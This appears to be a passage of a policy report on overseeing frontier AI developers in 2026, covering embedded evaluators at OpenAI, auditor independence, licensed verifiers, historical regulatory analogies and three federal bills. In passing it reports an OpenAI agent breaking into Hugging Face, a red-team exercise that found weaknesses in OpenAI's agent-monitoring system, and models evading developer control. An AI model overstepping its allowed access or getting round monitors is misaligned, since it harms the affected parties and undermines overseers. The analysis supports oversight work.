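| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's promise. He still welcomes them, since nobody forced OpenAI to sign. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

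In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

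Companies have some reason to be careful, because evaluators can leak secrets or have them stolen. METR's *Updates* reported in August that attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. That risk is a good reason to make assessors work on company laptops, but a poor reason to limit which employees they may talk to in OpenAI's own building.

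Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how much the terms matter. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs but pays it nothing else, and must approve the people it sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But many of the agent incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models, and if Transluce found a similar problem in one, it could not tell the public. It would tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings and can hear disputes about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is part of the foundation that controls the company.

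Apollo Research has six people embedded at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the evaluation's limits publicly as essential. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

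In its principles for assessors, OpenAI also asks for time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, September 2026). Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A frontier model may be out of date by then, so an open-ended delay could make a warning useless.

None of the four appears to have published an embedded assessment of OpenAI by early December. In October, however, METR released the results of a smaller exercise. One METR staff member and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found a number of new weaknesses. METR had found several at Anthropic in the same way in March. Companies can fix such weaknesses quickly and have good reason to. They would be under much more pressure to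 argue with an evaluator who concluded that a training run should stop.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small to check Anthropic and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

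Funding is less of a problem. METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, but it uses the companies' models for free. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could keep operating after a dispute with any one developer.

METR could not do the same work without the developers' cooperation, though. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company had to approve what METR disclosed about it. The companies could also leave the exercise quietly under a "silent exit option", and METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with them. An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access even if nobody pays it. The main weakness in Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is that banks can't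 opt out of supervision.

Financial auditors check accounts against published rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI model might undermine human control. She therefore wants the evidence made public, so that other researchers can argue about it. If she is right, redactions do more damage in AI than in an ordinary audit, because readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement as well as its facts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which the developer would state specific safety claims, such as "models have not tried to subvert our controls during internal use", and evaluators would try to disprove each one.

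### Government-licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed making outside oversight compulsory while leaving most of the work to private firms. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they would achieve it. Every developer must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government checks their results and can cancel their licences.

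Private regulators are attractive because governments have trouble hiring AI experts and writing rules as fast as the technology changes. A private regulator can pay more and rewrite its tests in a week. The government still has to know enough to notice when a licensed regulator is doing a bad job, which is hard, though easier than regulating every model itself.

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a voluntary version. A state would license "independent verification organisations", and developers that passed their checks would gain some protection in court. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took this approach. In early versions, the attorney general would have licensed the private bodies, and developers they certified would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled that year. The 2025 private-governance framework that opposes a central regulator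 offers similar protection from lawsuits.

The most important detail is how strong that protection is. Suppose a certified model gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient is injured. If certification is a complete defence, the patient gets nothing from the developer, even if the verifier was careless. If it only creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, the patient can still win, for example by showing that the developer hid a test result from the verifier. A presumption gives developers less reason to join, but they still have a reason to be careful after certification.

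Developers would normally choose and pay their verifier, which could reward leniency. If, for example, a strict verifier rejects 30 per cent of models and a lenient one 10 per cent, both charge $2 million, and each rejection costs the developer $100 million in lost sales, then choosing the lenient one saves an average of $20 million per model, ten times the fee. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later failed.

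Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove bad verifiers. The government could do that fairly well for frequent, visible harms by comparing how often each verifier's approved models cause injuries. It could not do so for a catastrophe that might never happen, because a lenient verifier and a strict one could both have perfect records until one occurred.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

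The Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for factories. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, which could fine a plant or shut it down. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013.

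The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random for a new system, in which they randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

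Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (smoke and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were honest only under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their character or skill.

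Plants in the group with reformed audits also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group. This modest drop came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose once the regulator could see their real emissions.

Under a similar fund for AI, developers would pay in and a public body such as CAISI would assign the evaluators. METR already has part of this independence because it refuses company money, but developers still choose whom to invite. The trial changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it cannot show which change helped most. Surprise repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are hard to copy in AI because two experts can examine the same model and disagree about whether it is deceiving them, whereas a second engineer can simply measure the same chimney again. There are also few evaluators to assign, and METR already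 works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly, had a strong legal mandate and could ground any plane. But it had long delegated much of the detailed checking to the manufacturers' own employees, who were checking the company that paid them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about two-fifths of those who responded reported feeling undue pressure.

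The 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

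Delegation was one failure, and the FAA's own decision after the first crash was another. The agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on one. So an official with good information and full legal power can still decide not to act. Defenders of delegation can also point out that American air travel became extremely safe while manufacturers did much of the checking, and that the FAA could never employ every specialist it needs. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who does this checking, and made it illegal to interfere with them.

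AI evaluators from METR or Apollo are more independent than the Boeing employees who checked Boeing's planes, since no developer pays their salaries. But like the FAA, they learn about late changes mainly from the company making them. A licensed verifier who certified a model in March would need to know if the developer trained it further in April, and would need enough technical staff to recognise why that mattered.

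### Employees who speak out

Employees notice things that a company would not think, or want, to show an evaluator. OpenAI's terms make it harder for evaluators to learn about them. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI can defend this as a way to protect secrets, and evaluators may ask to add people to the list. But a worried engineer would still hesitate to approach the team if her employer was going to hear about it.

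Money can also keep employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing valuable shares. The company dropped the practice after press reports and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

Federal whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that an employer has broken the law. These laws are little help with frontier models, because a company can run a dangerous experiment without breaking any federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would also protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would cover employees and contractors generally, while California's law covers only those whose job is to manage the risks. A worker who suffered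 retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, then go to federal court if the department did not decide in time, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not appear to have become law.

A whistleblower can be mistaken or have a grudge, and she may see only part of a project. An evaluator with access could check her claim, so the two sources would work better together than alone, provided that she can contact the evaluator confidentially.

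### Companies that refuse

A careless company has the most reason to keep evaluators out. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its trial risk assessments, but not xAI. xAI has since signed the White House accord, but it could still legally choose a lenient evaluator and show that evaluator very little.

Supporters of voluntary access can reasonably argue that customers such as hospitals and insurers could refuse to deal with a developer that has no credible evaluator. Voluntary work also trains people and tests methods that a future law would need, much as Cotra hopes. But this is only a partial answer, because customers can't penalise a refusal they don't know about, and developers can withdraw from voluntary access without announcing it.

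When a company refuses outside evaluators, an employee can sometimes disclose information about it, but only a law can force the company to admit them. The European Commission can already appoint experts to test a model without its developer's consent, and one draft bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside American companies.

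## What federal legislation would change

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside American AI companies. Its main rivals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR would keep a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while FRONTIER would let the developer release it unless the regulator steps in.

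### The three bills

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Seven weeks later, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that version would still override some state laws and omitted the draft's whistleblower protection. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws survive. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says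 they are still talking.

The bill's July text, which may differ in detail from the revision, defines a "large" developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and taken in more than $50 million. It would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also face an assessment by a government-licensed private verifier.

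The verifier would ask whether the developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about that. The regulator would have to cancel a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be too risky, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

FRONTIER improves on California's law by making any loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified. But a company that spent billions on training and sold nothing would escape most of the duties because it would have no revenue to meet the revenue test. The regulator could also raise the computing and spending thresholds but never lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities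 from less computing power, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the computing threshold.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | July text: more than 10^26 operations, at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue for most duties | Developers of advanced AI models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who regulates | A new under secretary of commerce | A new regulator in Commerce | Commerce, with CAISI setting requirements |
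| Who tests | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Approval before release | No | Yes | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Penalties and liability | July text: up to $1 million per violation per day | No new liability rule that Hashim and colleagues mention | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |
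| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Stage and start | Introduced in July, since revised; July text: rules due in 180 days, safety plans in a year | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft; emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI require a developer to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people meaningfully in charge of its research. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the sponsors are still asking experts for comments, so these terms could change. The draft's biggest weakness is its 18-month wait, during which a developer may replace its best model several times.

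### Releasing a model that can hack

Suppose a very large developer's model broke into copies of hospital and bank networks without human help during the company's own tests. The company has added filters that stop most hacking requests and wants to launch the model in a month. Assume each bill is fully in force, with FRONTIER in its July version.

Under FRONTIER, the developer would start with its own published plan, which must explain how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A cyberattack would count as a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the same thresholds as in California's law. A model that can shut down hospitals plausibly meets that test. The company could reply that its filters make an attack unlikely and that hospitals will use the model to find security flaws in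 their own systems. The verifier would judge whether those answers were adequate. If the verifier objected, the government could intervene, but the company would not need an official's approval to launch.

MONITOR would require approval before release. A verifier would test the model and the regulator would decide, so the company's one month would become however long the test and decision took. If the regulator was short of staff, the hospitals' security teams would wait too. Because the approval applies to release, it would do less about the months when the company was already running the model on its own computers.

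Under SAFE, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it even internally, and the commerce secretary could stop the launch if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous. If the model later broke into a clinic's network while doing an innocent task, the developer would be liable to the clinic. If a criminal got past the filters and ordered an attack, a judge would have to decide whether the developer was still liable, because the model would be doing what its user intended.

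Anthropic has been circulating a draft of its own that sets a much stricter test for stopping a launch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion but requires the danger to be imminent as well as foreseeable, and to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their work. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would override some state laws.

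Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this is much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The hospital example supports him, because an evaluator could show that the model was able to do enormous damage but would struggle to show that the damage was imminent before anyone outside the company had used it. Anthropic defends the draft in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), saying it would make developers test their most powerful models, publish what they find, submit to independent evaluation and keep strong security. The company has a commercial reason to want a demanding test for blocking a model, but it also has a fair one, since it lost Fable 5 in June over a jailbreak that, by its own account, other models could match.

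### What splitting the Atomic Energy Commission achieved

All three bills put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Congress has combined promotion and safety in one agency before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to protect the public from the plants' hazards. By the early 1970s, some of the commission's engineers doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work, and testified at public hearings that the agency had played down their concerns.

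In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and weapons. Because the NRC did not have to promote nuclear power, its officials could be judged on safety alone. The same law required company directors and officers to report serious defects to the NRC, and a 1978 amendment protected nuclear workers who raised safety concerns.

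But the NRC inherited the old commission's staff, licences and habits. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and nobody was hurt. An NRC inspector and an engineer at the manufacturer worried that the same thing could happen elsewhere, but no clear warning reached operators at other plants. In March 1979 much the same sequence partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants and that some of the old commission's promotional attitude had survived.

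Pressure to spare companies expense persisted. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant postpone an inspection, and the following March workers found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had agreed to the delay largely to save the company money. Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite complaint, that a regulator judged only on safety has no reason to care when its rules make plants too expensive to build. High interest rates and slow growth in demand also kept utilities from ordering reactors, so it is hard to say how much the NRC contributed to the lack of orders. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

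A separate AI regulator would likewise remove one conflict of interest and leave others. It would probably hire from the AI companies, because that is where the experts are. It would still answer to the president, who fired an NRC commissioner in June 2025 without giving a cause. The break-up is a good argument against leaving an AI regulator under a commerce secretary who wants to sell American AI abroad, but it does little to show that moving the regulator would be enough.

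Some members of Congress have proposed putting AI oversight in a department other than Commerce. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and a permanent ban on superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to start testing models for dangers such as loss of control, and developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The Energy Department has an advantage over Commerce because its laboratories already handle classified research on dangerous technology, but it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power.

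### Protecting a regulator from pressure and neglect

The head of FRONTIER's new office would have great power but little protection. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that every other under secretary of commerce needs Senate confirmation, while the July bill lets the commerce secretary appoint this one. The essay attributes this to a drafting quirk, since the earlier version gave the job to CAISI's director. A confirmation hearing would at least make the nominee publicly answer questions about ties to the industry.

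It is harder to protect officials from dismissal now that the Supreme Court has let presidents remove the heads of agencies like the FTC at will. But in *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head. Because the secretary, rather than the president, would appoint the under secretary, Congress could try to give the under secretary a fixed term and require a good reason for dismissal. A court might decide that an official with so much authority is too senior for such protection. The secretary could also still overrule the under secretary or refuse to sign a blocking order.

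Requiring an explanation is a weaker safeguard. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who sued.

Cutting a regulator's budget can weaken it while drawing less attention than dismissing its leaders. Congress and the Commerce Department decide each year how much to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose budget is $10 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. If five AI developers each spent $10 billion a year, a levy of 0.5 per cent on that spending would raise $250 million a year, 25 times CAISI's budget. Congress should set the rate by formula so that developers cannot bargain over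 it, as drug companies do with the Food and Drug Administration. The agency negotiates its fees with them every five years, and they get review deadlines in return.

Some of that money would have to go to salaries. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, far below what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. Congress already lets financial regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a release requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier model. It adds that with about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch, which favours SAFE's approach. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, the head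 of Fathom, who instead prefers competing verifiers whom the government holds accountable for real results.

Deadlines help against neglect because courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. The July bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write rules on safety plans, on licensing verifiers and on which changes to a model require a new assessment. If the under secretary missed that deadline, someone with standing could sue. A similar lawsuit could not enforce a duty to update the rules whenever the under secretary thinks it "appropriate". Requiring officials to publish their reasons for approving or blocking each model would also help, because readers could compare how officials treated rival companies.

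Congress could go further and let the public enforce the law. The Clean Air Act allows ordinary people to sue polluters, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it misses a mandatory duty. A similar provision in an AI law would avoid much of the barrier created by *Heckler v. Chaney*, under which courts leave enforcement to the agency. Plaintiffs would still have to show a concrete injury, because the Supreme Court said in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) that Congress cannot waive that requirement.

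State attorneys general are a more practical answer. Those who opted in could enforce the July bill's fines, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The president cannot fire them, and a company would have to persuade many of them, from both parties, to ignore a violation. Most have no AI experts, but the bill would partly make up for that by sending them the reports that developers and verifiers file.

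### Liability without a regulator

People injured by a product can usually sue its maker without an agency's approval, so liability is useful when regulators are captured or inactive. A developer that expects to pay for damage its model causes has a reason to prevent that damage, and insurers would want to see the developer's safeguards before covering it. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents that would not appear in a published safety plan.

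Ordinary negligence law requires a victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when there is no agreed standard of care for frontier models. SAFE's liability rule could ease this burden, depending on how the sponsors write it. If it held developers liable regardless of care, a clinic hacked by an AI agent would not need an expert to explain how OpenAI or Anthropic should have tested its model.

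The clinic would still have to prove which model the attackers used. That could be difficult because attackers hide their tracks, and the best evidence may be in the developer's own logs. If a criminal used one model to find a flaw and another to write the malicious code, each developer could blame the other or the criminal. American courts also often refuse damages for purely financial losses when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, and many cyberattacks cause only financial losses. Congress could require developers to keep logs, and could direct courts to presume that a developer's model caused the harm if its logs were missing.

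A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $500 million would be worth buying. But a developer worth $200 billion can lose no more than that, which makes its expected loss $200 million. The threat of lawsuits alone would not persuade it to spend $500 million on the safeguard.

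Compulsory insurance is a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together, the insurance and the fund would provide roughly $16 billion. The operators' liability is capped at that amount, and Congress would have to decide how to help anyone still unpaid. The cap was meant to encourage companies to build reactors, and AI developers might ask for one too.

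Compensation comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for a stolen medical record or a day's lost business, but money is little use to someone who has died. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of such a scheme to define, and thinks the other obligations would have few consequences without it. A careless developer will find thousands of potential plaintiffs harder to ignore than a regulator it expects never to act.

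### Limiting the national-security powers

None of this would stop the Pentagon from excluding another AI company as it did Anthropic. FRONTIER's July text leaves the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" out of its definition of catastrophic risk, so developers would not have to plan for what the military might lawfully do with their models.

Congress could narrow the exclusion power by amending Section 4713, the law on which the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion. It could replace "any person" with "adversary", as in the older Section 3252, or state that openly disclosed contract terms are not manipulation. It could also require, under both laws, the intelligence assessment that it deleted from Section 3252 in 2024. Someone other than the official negotiating the contract would then judge the risk. The Pentagon could object that a domestic supplier might become dangerous without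 working for an enemy, for example by hiding serious flaws in its software. But the Pentagon could still debar such a company under ordinary procurement rules, after hearing the company's side.

The House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would allow compulsory supply orders only in declared emergencies. Export controls have prompted less legislation, but in August a group of senators asked the administration what legal authority it meant to use to restrict models, and whether it would again apply export controls to foreigners inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). They also asked which officials make these decisions, which a statute would normally specify.

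The original dispute was about weapons and surveillance, areas where the law sets few limits. A Pentagon directive says that autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this is department policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. The defence acts for 2024 and 2025 add reporting requirements but do not forbid any weapon. The 2024 act requires the secretary to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, and the 2025 act requires regular reports on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed.

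During the dispute with Anthropic, Schiff said he would write a bill to limit the use of AI in warfare and surveillance, and his office considered adding it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill is a sensible place for such limits because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades and presidents seldom veto it. A rule might require a human to approve each lethal attack. Commanders would object that a ship under fire from dozens of missiles cannot wait for someone to approve each shot, so the rule would need to treat defence against incoming weapons differently from attacks on people.

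Much of the surveillance problem is that agencies can buy information, such as phone locations, that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. AI makes it far easier to combine such records into a picture of one person's life. In April 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill against these purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. Enacting it would achieve part of what Anthropic sought in its contract.

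### The main objections

Critics say that regulation would cost too much and protect the companies able to pay for it. A developer just above FRONTIER's lower threshold spends about $330 million a year on AI. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add 6 per cent to that developer's spending, and 0.6 per cent for a developer just above the higher threshold. The burden would fall harder on smaller developers, but even the smallest one covered spends hundreds of millions of dollars, and a start-up below the lower threshold would pay nothing. Congress could narrow the gap by charging fees in proportion to spending and by having the government do the testing free.

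Delay is a more serious objection to MONITOR. If five developers each released six models a year, and each review took ten experts six weeks, the regulator would need about 40 full-time experts. At $400,000 each, including equipment and offices, they would cost $16 million a year, which is more than CAISI's current budget but a small sum for the federal government. Finding the experts would be harder. Congress could set a deadline for each decision, but it would have to choose what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would leave the public unprotected if the regulator lacked resources, while keeping the model blocked would let a hostile or overworked regulator withhold a useful model from the public.

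The administration's main objection is competition from China. This objection is strongest against SAFE's limits on how fast a model's abilities may grow, because Chinese developers would not have to obey them. Supporters can reply that the power to set these limits is optional, and that an American company that loses control of its own system is also a danger to Americans. The objection is weaker against incident reports, outside tests and better security, which slow development only a little. Better security would also make it harder for China to steal a model. The government also held back American models in June without publishing any criteria, and a statute with written criteria would let companies plan.

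Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want more than FRONTIER offers. In their letter, they asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and protection for strong state laws. FRONTIER would require audits and leave stronger state laws in place, but it contains no binding federal safety standards.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Bills that have not passed die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that, before the election, some Democrats feared Republicans would rush through a bill of their own in the old Congress's final weeks. One candidate was a draft that John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.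 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Senate negotiators wanted to create a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but also to override state laws.

Democrats agree more about the need for a law than about its contents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it and will have a large say over any bill. In October she published six principles covering catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights the role she wants the government to have in testing. That puts her closer to SAFE than to FRONTIER on who should examine a model,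 and far from Sanders's ban.

Republican votes will still matter. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Trump has opposed legislation, and in March the White House advised against a new AI regulator. Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three bills. But Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2026, told reporters in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

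An emergency power to halt a model, perhaps together with compulsory incident reports, therefore has a better chance of passing than a licensing system. On its own, the power would add little to public protection. The commerce secretary halted Fable 5 without it, and it would not oblige anyone to test models, publish the results or act on a warning. Democrats would do better to vote for it in exchange for deadlines, published reasons and money for CAISI, all of which would be smaller concessions for the administration than a licensing system.

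Committee chairs don't need the president's signature to investigate. From January they can subpoena the unpublished review framework, question Lutnick under oath about the June order, and ask CAISI why it stopped publishing its safety reports.
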